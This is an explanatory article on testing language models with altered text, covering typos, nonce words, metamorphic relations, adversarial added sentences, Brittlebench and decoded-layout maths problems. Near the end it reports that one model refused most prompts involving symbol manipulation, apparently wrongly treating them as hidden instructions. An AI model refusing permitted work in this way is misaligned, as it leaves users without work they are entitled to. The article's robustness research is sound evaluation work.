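# Testing Language Models with Altered, Recombined and Nonsense Text

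## How altered text can test a language model

Altered-text testing is a family of methods for examining language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The tester deliberately changes an ordinary question or passage and checks how this affects the model's answer. Some changes are small, such as a spelling mistake or a new number. Others join two problems into one, shuffle the words of a sentence, or replace familiar words with invented ones. Because the tester knows what changed, a wrong answer can be a clue to why the model failed, which is seldom true of a wrong answer to an ordinary exam question.

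A language model produces text by repeatedly computing what is likely to come next. Software first cuts the input into tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, or punctuation marks. During training, the model processes an enormous body of writing, called its training text, and predicts each next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, to make the token that came next more probable. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions. Some also train it to write out intermediate steps before it answers, which makes it a reasoning model. The tests examine the trained model, after these adjustments have stopped.

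The usual way to measure such a model is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to score and compare models. The answers that count as correct make up the answer key. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 arithmetic problems right. It may well be good at arithmetic. But copies of the questions or answers may have sat in its training text, a problem known as contamination, and then some of the 950 are recall. Or the problems may share a quirk, so that a crude habit such as subtracting whenever "gives away" appears works nearly every time. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, pointed out that even questions held back from training tend to share the biases of the training data, so that accuracy on them can overstate how well a model will do in use. A single average also makes it hard to see where a model fails. (Errors in the answer key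 muddy the score further.)

A model that does well on hard problems may still fail easy ones. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the scientists behind that year's International AI Safety Report found that general-purpose models excel in complex settings but fail at simple tasks such as counting objects. A model's score on one benchmark can also rise while the model gets worse at something the benchmark doesn't measure. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small reasoning model only on complete problems with checkable answers. Its accuracy on a benchmark of school arithmetic rose from 83.7% to 93.9%, but its score for handling problems with a missing fact fell from 22.8 to 8.7.

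### The problem of knowing the right answer

New test text comes without answers to check a model's output against. Software engineers call whatever decides that an output is right or wrong a test oracle, and they call the lack of one the oracle problem. According to the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), the problem typically arises because the expected output is unknown, ambiguous or too expensive to obtain. Paying people to write answers works for a few thousand questions. In *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) argues that this approach fails for language models because their failures can be rare and depend on exact phrasing, so testers often need millions of inputs to be confident in a model. People may also disagree about which answers are correct.

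A tester starts with a question that somebody has already answered, called the seed item, and makes a deliberate change they can describe, called a perturbation. If the tester understands the change, they can work out how it affects the answer. For example, a seed item might be "Ana picks 12 apples and gives away 5. How many are left?" The answer is 7.

| Change | Altered text | Right response |
|---|---|---|
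| Typo | Ana piks 12 appels and gives away 5. How many are left? | 7 |
| Irrelevant clause | Ana, whose brother is 9, picks 12 apples and gives away 5. How many are left? | 7 |
| Invented word | Ana picks 12 tolmets and gives away 5. How many are left? | 7 |
| Changed number | Ana picks 12 apples and gives away 6. How many are left? | 6 |
| Missing number | Ana picks 12 apples and gives away some. How many are left? | No single answer |
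| Joined problem | Ana picks 12 apples and gives away 5. Ben has twice as many as Ana has left. How many does Ben have? | 14 |

The top three rows are answer-preserving edits, so the tester can require the same answer as before. The tester doesn't need to know that the answer is 7 and can just give the model both versions and compare its replies. This takes very little work, but a model that replies 8 to both versions passes. Comparing replies measures consistency, and the tester needs an answer key for the seed to measure correctness as well.

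The changed number and the joined problem are answer-changing edits, for which the tester requires a particular new answer. A short program can work out that answer if the seed has a clear structure. It can treat 12 and 5 as slots, calculate the answer as the first slot minus the second, and turn one old problem into thousands of new ones with answers. Researchers call each of these a template variant. The joined problem works the same way with one more operation, 2 × (12 − 5) = 14. Sometimes the tester knows only which way the answer should move. If Ana gives away more apples than before, fewer must be left, so any higher answer is wrong.

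In the remaining case, a number is missing, and the model has to notice that the question has no single answer. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls a question answerable if the given facts support exactly one answer, and under-specified otherwise. If Ana gives away "some" of her 12 apples and the question is how many she has left, every whole number from 0 to 11 fits, so the tester knows that no single number can be right.

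Grading the reply is harder here, because there is no figure to compare it with. Tong and colleagues sort replies into five kinds, which are easy to picture with the apples. The model may:

- answer "7" as if nothing were missing;
- say that it will assume Ana gave away 5, and answer 7;
- say that the question cannot be answered as it stands;
- answer "12 minus the number she gave away";
- ask how many she gave away.

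In training they scored these −1, −0.3, 0.3, 0.6 and 1. The order is a judgement about what helps a user, and another tester could reasonably rank the formula above asking a question back. For a test, the important thing is to fix the order before looking at the replies.

### What a wrong answer would suggest

A model's results on these variants mean little unless it gets the seed right. If it can't subtract 5 from 12, we can't attribute its failure on the version with typos to the typos.

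If the model answers the seed question correctly but fails on the version with "piks" and "appels", the likely cause is spelling. A misspelled word usually breaks into different tokens from the correct one, so the two questions differ more as input to the model than they do to a human reader. Researchers call it brittleness when changing only the surface of a question changes whether the model answers correctly. Failure on the version with the nine-year-old brother suggests a different problem, especially if the answer is −2 or 16, the results of subtracting or adding the irrelevant 9. Such an answer would suggest that the model uses whatever numbers appear in the question without working out which of them matter.

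"Tolmets" is a nonce word, a meaningless invented word that follows the spelling patterns of English. (Researchers call a text Jabberwocky when nonce words replace all its content words and only the grammar is kept.) The answer doesn't depend on what a tolmet is, so a wrong number would suggest that the model's subtraction relies on familiar objects and stock phrases. A reply that asks what a tolmet is would be harder to classify, because the question is unnecessary but hardly an arithmetic failure. The tester should decide beforehand how to count such replies.

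When the number is changed, the specific wrong answer is the most informative part of the result. An answer of 18 means that the model added. An answer of 7 suggests that it recalled the original problem, which would point to contamination, but it could also be an ordinary slip, because 7 is only one away from the correct 6. The size of the edit therefore matters as well as its type. Changing the 5 to a 9 would make a better test, because the right answer would then be 3 and a 7 would be hard to explain as careless arithmetic.

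A model that confidently answers "7" to the question with the missing number may have failed to detect the gap, or it may have detected it and answered anyway. Gu and colleagues separated the two cases by having a second model read the reasoning before each answer, and they checked its judgements against human ones. Even after they had trained one reasoning model on problems of this kind, it detected the gap in 77.8% of cases but declined to answer in only 63.6%. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found across 20 datasets that training for reasoning made models worse at declining unanswerable questions, by 24% on average.

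The joined problem needs the most care. A reply of 24 means that the model doubled Ana's original 12, and a reply of 7 means that it stopped after the first step. Before attributing a wrong answer to the combination, the tester has to pose the second step on its own: Ana has 7 apples, Ben has twice as many, how many does Ben have? A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will get both right only 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) if the errors are independent. Only accuracy well below 81% would then suggest that the model has difficulty carrying one result into the next step.

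These interpretations depend on a pattern of failures, since a single failure proves little. Models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so a model can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Testers therefore apply the same change to many seeds and compare the failure rates.

### Where the methods came from

The idea of testing with invented words comes from child psychology. Jean Berko, in *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958), wanted to know whether children learn the rules for word endings or just memorise the words. A child who says "witches" may have heard the word, but a child who says "gutches" must have a rule, because no child has heard the plural of "gutch". Berko showed children between four and seven pictures of imaginary creatures and actions, and read out an unfinished text for them to complete: this is a wug, now there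 is another one, there are two ____.

Berko put the same items to twelve adults to get an answer key. All of them said "wugs". Where the adults split, as they did between "heafs" and "heaves", Berko accepted both. Among the children, 76% of preschoolers and 97% of first-graders said "wugs". "Glass" and the invented "tass" take the same plural ending, but 99% of first-graders could produce "glasses" and only 39% produced "tasses". Testing only real words would have suggested that the children knew a rule that most of them could not yet apply to a new word.

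Testing with random text has a separate history in software. *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989) describes a stormy night when rain on a telephone line put stray characters into the commands of a computer scientist working from home. The researchers were surprised that these characters crashed standard programs. They wrote a program called fuzz to generate random characters and fed its output to 88 Unix utilities. On the six systems they tested broadly, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the programs crashed or hung. The University of Wisconsin dates the original project to a graduate class in autumn 1988 and the journal publication to December 1990.

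Miller and his co-workers dealt with the oracle problem by checking only whether a program crashed or ran forever, not whether its output was correct. That standard is of little use for judging a language model's answers, because a model normally returns fluent text whatever input it receives.

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) set a stricter standard in *Metamorphic Testing*. They objected to setting aside tests that a program had passed, since a passed test can be the starting point for a harder one. In one of their examples, a program that looks up numbers in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 correctly finds 25 in sixth place. But the program has a bug that makes it skip an entry, and the tester discovers this by searching for 25's neighbours, 18 and 40, which the program fails to find. A language model that solves a famous problem but fails on its nearest variants would be much like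 this program.

Another of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. Its answer is hard to check when the network is large. But if every link can be travelled both ways, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. The tester can therefore swap the two points and run the program again. If the distances differ, the program has a fault. This rule can fail when some links are one-way, so the tester has to know when it applies.

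Such a rule is called a metamorphic relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as R_i ⇒ R_o, meaning that if a relation R_i holds between the inputs, a relation R_o must hold between the outputs. For the typo in the apple problem, R_i is "the second question is the first with spelling mistakes" and R_o is "the two answers are equal". If the second question instead had one more apple given away, R_o would be "the second answer is one less than the first".

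*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) was an early and striking use of altered text in language research. The systems of that time were far smaller than today's language models and did only one job. Given a Wikipedia paragraph and a question, they picked out the words in the paragraph that answered it. The benchmark was SQuAD, which has 107,785 questions. Its F1 score, out of 100, measures how much the chosen words overlap with the correct ones. The best system scored 84.7, compared with 91.2 for people.

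Jia and Liang added one sentence to the end of the paragraph and left the question and the right answer unchanged. Their main method, AddSent, built the sentence from the question. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", they changed ABC to NBC and domestic to foreign, chose the false answer "Central Park" from a fixed list, and combined these into the statement "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Paid workers corrected the grammar and removed sentences that contradicted the true answer. The procedure then kept whichever remaining sentence made the system do worst.

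Across sixteen systems, the average score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. In 96.6% of the failures, the system took its answer from the added sentence. A second method, AddAny, added ten English words with no regard for grammar and lowered the average score of four systems to 6.7. It chose the words by trying many candidates, including words from the question, and keeping those that lowered a given system's score most. Words chosen against one system cut its score to 2.7, but another system still scored 48.8 on the same text. The 6.7 average therefore measures how far a deliberate search could lower these systems' scores, and doesn't estimate how they would have handled random gibberish.

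Selection also affects the AddSent results. People's scores fell from 92.6 to 79.5 on the worst-case sentences, but only to 89.2 when Jia and Liang instead added one approved sentence at random. The four systems that they studied most closely still dropped to between 39.0 and 46.9 with the random sentence. I think this version is the fairest evidence in the study because it doesn't pick out the worst of several attempts. Jia and Liang also checked 100 failures by hand and found only one where the added sentence could pass for a real answer.

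They also trained a system on paragraphs with added sentences, which raised its score on AddSent from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different false answers, the retrained system scored only 39.2, apparently because it had learned to ignore the last sentence.

Three years later Ribeiro and colleagues turned such experiments into a general scheme, CheckList, with three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple new questions with its own answer key. An invariance test makes an edit that should not change the answer and requires the same output. A directional expectation test requires the output to change in a stated way, or at least not to move in the wrong direction. Ribeiro and colleagues tried CheckList on programs that judge whether a text is favourable or unfavourable. In late 2019 Google's commercial program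 failed 76.4% of one set of simple sentences with negations, and its output changed in 20.8% of cases when only a place name was changed. When an insult such as "You are lame" was added to messages about airlines, the program rated 34.6% of them as noticeably more favourable than before. CheckList has no separate type for questions without an answer, but a tester can include them in a minimum functionality test with "cannot tell" as the correct answer.

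Cho and colleagues have since collected 191 metamorphic relations from 44 papers. Most require the output to stay the same when the input is altered, others require it to change, and one joins two questions and requires answers to both. They ran 36 of the relations in about 560,000 tests on three models from before 2025 (GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2), and the models broke the relation 18% of the time on average. But they read through 937 of these apparent failures and found that only about 60% were genuine. Terragni attributes the false alarms largely to language itself, because a misspelling can turn one word into another, a paraphrase can shift the meaning, and two different replies can both be acceptable.

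## Noise, rewording and scrambling that leave the answer unchanged

A test built on edits that are meant to leave the answer unchanged works only if they do. Researchers who published such tests in 2026 took very different amounts of care to ensure this, and some of their disagreements result from this difference.

### Typos, stray spaces and padding

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, put together 15 edits and a program that applies them to any benchmark made of text. Meta published the study in March 2026 and revised it in October. The edits fall into four families:

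- Word-level edits misspell words, delete small words such as "of", put spaces around punctuation, scatter runs of extra spaces, join neighbouring words or split single ones.
- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at the beginning and end of the text.
- Augmentation adds a persona for the model to adopt, an emotional phrase or an explanatory restatement.
- Paraphrasing swaps in synonyms, changes the sentence structure or rewrites the question freely. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the paraphrases.

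At its default setting, the typo program misspells each word with probability 0.5, far more often than most people do. Importantly, it leaves equations and mathematical expressions unchanged.

Romanou and colleagues count an edit as preserving meaning if the same answer is still correct and the question still contains everything needed to reach it. They had GPT-5 apply this standard to the four riskiest edits (typos, deleted small words, joined words and split words), with 100 questions for each edit on each of six benchmarks. It found lost information in 5 of the 2,400 questions. Three human experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 in 94% of cases. The failures included a split in the phrase "greater than" and a missing "of" between two quantities. The check didn't test whether the edits made the questions harder to read.

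The models were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025, and six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Three of these six were Qwen3 models from 2025 and three were Llama models from 2024. The six benchmarks were multiple-choice and covered general knowledge, science, mathematics, logic and common misconceptions. The table gives each model's accuracy on the unedited questions, then how many percentage points it lost under the most damaging edit in each family.

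| Model | Unedited | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

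Typos and spacing changes lower every model's score by 6 to 10 points. Paraphrases lower the scores of seven of the eight models by at most about a point. GPT-5 loses more, apparently mainly on some of the benchmarks, since the estimate of its loss ranges from 0.7 to 12.4 points depending on which benchmarks are averaged. Romanou and colleagues also warn that paraphrases written by a language model may make questions easier, because such a model tends to replace odd phrasing with standard phrasing. The small losses in the last column may therefore make the models look more robust to rewording than they are.

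The study's headline figure, a drop of about 21%, comes from the smallest Llama model, whose accuracy halved when quotation marks surrounded the question. When the prompt also included a few solved examples, the quotation marks lowered this model's accuracy from 33.1% to 10.7%, below the 25% or so expected from guessing among four options. The scoring program accepted only a letter inside a particular tag, so accuracy probably fell because many replies contained no answer the program could find, not because the model had lost knowledge.

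The table also shows worst cases. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points on its worst word-level edit, runs of extra spaces, but only 0.2 points on spaces around punctuation. Its average loss over all six word-level edits was 3.2 points. GPT-5 lost 9.3 points on its worst word-level edit and 5.5 on average.

A single edit changed the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, though a swap between two neighbours is enough to count as a change. Romanou and colleagues also measured how far the order moved, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when two orders are identical. Among six models, swapping one pair of neighbours gives a correlation of 0.94, and swapping three separate pairs gives 0.83. The average was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, 0.82 for typos and 0.63 for padding with line breaks. Typos therefore changed the order about as much as three swaps would, and padding changed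 it considerably more.

The effects of edits can also compound. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of school and professional subjects, applying two edits in sequence lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by up to about 45 points. The order of the edits affected accuracy.

Two further benchmarks asked for written solutions. On programming tasks, word-level edits took Qwen3-32B from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model had copied the damage into its own code, writing "numbe r" for "number", so the programs would not run even where their logic was sound. On the school arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, padding took the same model from 65.1% to 20.5%, while augmentation raised the 2024 Llama 3.3 model from 53.8% to 65.6%. Those starting scores are suspiciously low. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the same Llama model at 95% on a sample of unedited GSM8K questions.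 Something in the Brittlebench set-up was evidently lowering its score by about 40 points before any edit, and an edit that happened to worsen or fix that problem would look like a large effect on arithmetic.

### Separating hard questions from fragile ones

Some questions defeat a model in every wording, while others it gets right in one wording and wrong in another. An average score doesn't distinguish the two. It can even stay level while many answers change, if an edit fixes as many answers as it spoils. Romanou and colleagues separate them with a standard result in statistics, the law of total variance. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, D the question, and P the wording:

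Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

The first term on the right measures how much the questions differ in difficulty. It is the variance, across questions, of the share of each question's wordings that the model answers correctly. The second term measures sensitivity to wording. It is the variance in correctness across the wordings of each question, averaged over the questions. The brittleness score is the second term divided by the total.

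Suppose a model answers three questions in four wordings each.

| Question | Correct answers out of 4 | Share correct | Variance across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When an outcome is either 1 or 0 and the share of 1s is p, the variance is p(1 − p). For question B this gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Over the whole table, 6 of 12 answers are correct, so the total variance is also 0.25. The part due to wording is the average of the last column, (0 + 0.25 + 0) / 3 = 0.083. The part due to difficulty is the variance of the shares 1, 0.5 and 0 around their mean of 0.5, which is (0.25 + 0 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.167. The two parts add up to 0.25, and brittleness is 0.083 / 0.25, or one third.

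For most of the open-weight models, wording accounted for roughly half of the variance. For the two commercial models the share was lower but still above about a quarter. A large share can be a small problem if the total variance is small. For example, a model that answers nine questions correctly in all four wordings and a tenth in two of the four gets 38 of 40 answers right. Its total variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, and the part due to wording is 0.25 / 10 = 0.025, so its brittleness is 0.025 / 0.0475, or 53%. By this measure it is more brittle than the model in the table, which got half its answers wrong.

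The same arithmetic helps explain why wording accounted for over half of the variance on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, but for less on the other four benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models have reached a similar level on these two, so the remaining differences between them come from how they handle a question's wording.

The score is biased upward because each model answered each version only once. If a model would have changed its answer on a second try at the same wording, the formula still counts the change as sensitivity to wording. Romanou and colleagues therefore describe the wording term as an upper bound. They ran Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature zero, where a model picks the most probable token at each step, which should reduce the bias but not remove it. Harsher edits would also raise every score, so a brittleness of one half is meaningful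 only when compared with another model's score on the same edits.

### Synonyms, grammar and the direction of a question

Paraphrasing had little effect on most models in Brittlebench. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, seem to show the opposite. They tested 23 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on MMLU, on 1,000 questions from the reading benchmark SQuAD that Jia and Liang had used, and on AMEGA, a set of clinical cases with open-ended questions. For one version of each text, a Llama model replaced words with synonyms. For another, a program analysed each sentence's grammar and chose a suitable change, such as active to passive, which the Llama model then made.

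Replacing words with synonyms lowered MMLU scores by 7.7 points on average, while changing the grammar lowered them by 1.6. Kostić and colleagues conclude that language models rely more on surface patterns of words than on abstract linguistic competence.

One of their examples suggests another reading. The original question says that Abraham Maslow thought some motives more imperative to survival than others, and asks which approach expresses this. The synonym version changes the correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", to "Ladder of necessities", and a wrong option, "Expectancy-value", to "Anticipation-benefit". The correct letter is still D, but the question tests whether somebody knows the name of Maslow's theory, and a psychology student might also hesitate with that name removed.

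Two of their other results fit this reading. In SQuAD, where the Llama model had to leave the words of the answer untouched, synonym edits lowered F1 by 3.4 points and grammar edits by 2.7. Most of the gap between the two kinds of edit disappears once the answer is protected. On MMLU, larger models lost more, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss. This fits the idea that the edits deleted technical terms, since the models that knew those terms had the most to lose, whereas a crude reliance on familiar words might have hurt the small models most. The smallest model scored 13.3% on the original questions and lost nothing. On the other two benchmarks, larger models tended to lose less.

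The 7.7-point loss therefore combines brittleness and missing information in unknown proportions. The models' ranking on MMLU hardly changed under either edit, with rank correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. The rankings were less stable on SQuAD and AMEGA, where the average losses were smaller, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.93.

Wording also mattered less than one might expect in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, a Google Research study of factual recall. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model that gets a fact wrong lacks the fact or fails to retrieve it. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article up to the point where the answer appears, then either had it continue the text or asked it a question. The model passed if it was right in more than half of eight attempts at either task. They then asked about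 the fact without the article, in two directions with two wordings each. One direction asks where the band Oasis played its first gig, and the other asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Reversing the question changes the answer, so this is strictly an answer-changing edit, but it concerns the same fact.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored between 95% and 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them without writing out their reasoning. Yet Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between the two wordings in 104 statistical comparisons. GPT-5 did, however, recall more of its stored facts when the question ran in the same direction as the article (82.9%) than when it ran in the opposite direction (74.0%). The reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form, so the model could recognise an answer that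 it had failed to produce.

Rarity mattered even more. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages, close to the 99.5% for the most visited, but it could recall only 63.3% of the stored rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the stored popular ones. Reasoning before answering let such models recall 40% to 65% of the stored facts they could not recall directly.

Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from how the two were defined. A model counted as having stored a fact if it passed either of two tasks, but it counted as knowing the fact only if it passed all four questions. A model that passed each question 90% of the time, independently, would pass all four only 66% of the time. The comparisons between directions, and between rare and popular facts, don't depend on this difference in definitions, so they are more reliable.

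### Why misspelled words cause trouble

A typo often splits a word into tokens that rarely occur together in ordinary writing, whereas a paraphrase still uses familiar tokens. Zhu and colleagues tested whether this explains the damage. They altered 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the words in questions from four benchmarks, either by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or by swapping two adjacent letters. In a third version, they added fillers such as "um" and "you know" to the unaltered questions, which lengthened the text without breaking any tokens.

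Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model from 2026, scored 84.5% on the unaltered GSM8K questions. With 10% of words affected, its score fell to 70.6% when the errors were wrong keystrokes and to 56.9% when they were swapped letters. With fillers, it scored 84.0%. The three other small models, all from 2024, showed the same pattern.

Zhu and colleagues argue that broken words give the model the wrong tokens and also shift its attention, the calculation that sets how much each token draws on the others, towards the fragments. Their evidence is uneven, and the best of it is probably an analysis of 4,160 answers that were correct before the edit. The more a typo had fragmented the text, the more likely the answer was to become wrong. The link was stronger after they adjusted for the change in length, with an increase of one standard deviation in fragmentation going with 2.84 times the odds of a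 wrong answer.

They also ran a direct comparison on 500 GSM8K questions, adding neutral words to the text without typos so that it had as many tokens as the text with typos. This comparison is much less convincing, because it did not reproduce the loss it was supposed to explain. The 2024 model Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.2% with the extra words, 64.2% with wrong keys and 68.2% with swapped letters. In the main experiment, swapped letters at the same error rate had lowered its score to 42.0%.

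In a third experiment, Zhu and colleagues intervened while a model processed a misspelled question, substituting the attention pattern from the correctly spelled version, the representations of the correct tokens, or both. Restoring attention alone lowered accuracy in all four models, clearly in three. This would make sense if the model was then attending firmly to the wrong tokens. Restoring both recovered between 45% and 71% of the lost accuracy in three models. Each condition used only 100 questions, but the results support the idea that the damage to attention and the damage to token representations are linked.

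The number of fragments can't fully explain the loss of accuracy. Zhu and colleagues also imitated the errors that scanning software makes when it misreads printed letters, and tested them on the 2024 model Llama 3.3 70B. These errors broke up the tokens more than swapped letters did, yet the model still scored 91% on arithmetic, compared with 95% on clean text and 79% with swapped letters. They suggest that scanning errors produce fragments that appear often in the model's training text.

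The effect of a typo also depends on what it hits. In a sample of GSM8K answers that had been correct before the letter swaps, 77% became wrong when a swap hit a number and 33% when it hit only words. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that numbers are hard to reconstruct. A number appears once and can't be inferred from the rest of the problem. But a swap can also change the correct answer. If 48 apples become 84 and the answer key stays the same, a model that solves the new problem correctly is marked wrong. It is hard to say how much of the loss on GSM8K comes from items like this. Romanou and colleagues avoided the problem by shielding mathematical expressions from typos.

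Repairing the text first gave limited help. A spell-checker recovered 30% of the loss in one condition but made results worse in others, because it sometimes corrected scrambled words to the wrong word. It also cannot detect swapped digits, such as 48 changed to 84. When one model rewrote the questions before answering, its accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions about passages fell from 73% to 13%, because it had changed parts of the passage that the answers depended on.

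Earlier work on scrambled letters shows that models can still read text when its tokens are broken. In *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023), Cao, Kojima and colleagues gave models sentences such as "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs" and asked for the original, "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters". The sentences came from recent news, so the models were unlikely to have memorised them. The researchers measured edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. GPT-4, the strongest model of that year, removed about 95% of the distance between the scrambled sentence and the original, even when every letter of every word could move. Other models did well only when the first and last letters of each word stayed in place.

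The 2023 study also included algebra problems, in which Cao and colleagues scrambled the words but kept the numerals intact. When all the words in the question were scrambled, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 66.9% to 64.2%, and the older GPT-3.5's fell from 52.8% to 29.9%. GPT-4 lost less accuracy from this scrambling than the small models lost from occasional typos.

Scrambled text also keeps more information than it appears to. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, counted the English words that become indistinguishable when the order of their inner letters is ignored, as "form" and "from" do. In the British National Corpus, a large collection of British writing and speech, they found 1,372 such words among about 1.09 million distinct words. Ignoring the order of all letters raised the count to 13,904, still under 1.3%.

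When a scrambled word has more than one possible reading, context usually shows which was meant. Sperduti and Moreo hid the ambiguous word in about 2.6 million sentences and had BERT, a language model from 2018, choose between the candidates. It picked the right one 96.6% of the time. The other words were spelled correctly, so context would help less in a fully scrambled sentence, but the result still explains why restoring one is possible. Numbers are harder to restore because any order of the digits 4 and 8 gives a valid number, and the context of a maths problem rarely rules one out.

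### Problems that the model has to decode first

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, rearranged text far more drastically, but without losing any information, and told the model how to undo the change. They wrote 13 transformations and applied them to problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students. Six of the transformations are easy to show on a short phrase.

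| Transformation | What becomes of "Ana picks 12 apples" |
|---|---|
| Words in reverse order | apples 12 picks Ana |
| Letters of each word reversed | anA skcip 21 selppa |
| Alternating with the words of a second problem | Ana Ben picks has 12 three apples hats |
| Wrapped terms | Ana picks 12 3(apples), with a note that "3(apples)" means "apples" |
| Double negation | Ana picks not not 12 apples |
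| Horizontal snake | "Ana picks" on one row, "selppa 21" on the next |

Of the other seven, two mix in a second problem line by line or character by character, one reverses the order of the sentences, and one replaces words with their opposites and supplies a glossary. The last three arrange the characters in a zigzag across several rows, around the edge of a rectangle, or down one column of a grid and up the next.

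Golikov and colleagues used a program to confirm that the original problem could be rebuilt exactly after each transformation. In the prompt, they described the rule in plain English (except for the double negation, which needs no description) and instructed the model to restore the problem before solving it. They took eight attempts at each problem from commercial models and 16 from open-weight models, and counted an attempt as wrong if it hit the 32,000-token limit.

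Accuracy fell by an average of 3% across the transformations for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell by 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nvidia's small open-weight model Nemotron-7B. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52%, but mainly because it refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols, and refusals counted as errors. Golikov and colleagues suspect its safety filters wrongly flagged the strange text as an attempt to hide forbidden instructions.

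Replacing or wrapping words lowered each model's score only a little, but changing the layout lowered scores a great deal. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text snaked along rows and 65% when it snaked along columns. Qwen3-30B scored 16% with rows and about 1% with columns. A tokenizer cuts text from left to right, so a word written down a column reaches the model as single characters scattered among those of other words. When the characters of two problems alternated, Qwen3-30B solved none of the problems.

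Golikov and colleagues read these results as evidence of fragile mathematical reasoning. For the grids this goes too far, because they scored only the final answer. The transformed problem is a joined problem, with decoding as its first step and mathematics as its second, so a model that is good at mathematics would still score zero if it couldn't decode the text. To attribute the failures to mathematics, they would have had to check whether the model had restored the text correctly. The token limit also makes the scores harder to interpret. On the rectangle, Nemotron-7B wrote 27,000 tokens on average and got every problem wrong, and many of those attempts presumably reached the limit.

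Golikov and colleagues ran one experiment without any decoding. They put several unrelated, unaltered problems into a single prompt, had the model solve them in order, and scored only the last. All five open-weight models, from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, did worse on the last problem as the number of earlier ones grew. The commercial models were less affected, but because of cost they were tested only on single problems and sequences of four.

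Their explanation is that a model's earlier work distracts it. They measured attention in the smaller models during the fourth problem of a sequence. In the middle and late stages of the calculation, between 10% and 16.5% of attention went to the three earlier problems and their solutions. This is consistent with distraction, but they didn't test the explanation by altering the attention. Attention that looks misplaced may still be useful, since accuracy fell when Zhu and colleagues suppressed attention to unusual tokens in misspelled questions.

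### Do typos still trouble the strongest models?

Golikov and colleagues describe the leading commercial models as largely resilient, apart from Claude's refusals, while Romanou and colleagues find them about as sensitive as open-weight models. Yet the leading models' losses are similar in the two studies. GPT-5.4 lost 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8% in Golikov and colleagues' tests. In Brittlebench, the worst drops from the four families average 2.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.1 for GPT-5.

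The results differ mainly in how the comparison models performed. Open-weight models lost between 3.6 and 11.5 points on average in Brittlebench, but about half their accuracy on the transformed competition problems. Typos modestly affect every model, but small models can barely read a problem off a grid, so a loss of 8% looks resilient by comparison.

Still, it is surprising that a model loses as much to typos as to text written around a rectangle. This is partly because the two studies score differently. The Brittlebench averages use only the most damaging edit in each family, with one run per edit, and taking the worst of several noisy results exaggerates the loss. Golikov and colleagues averaged over all 13 transformations and at least eight attempts per problem.

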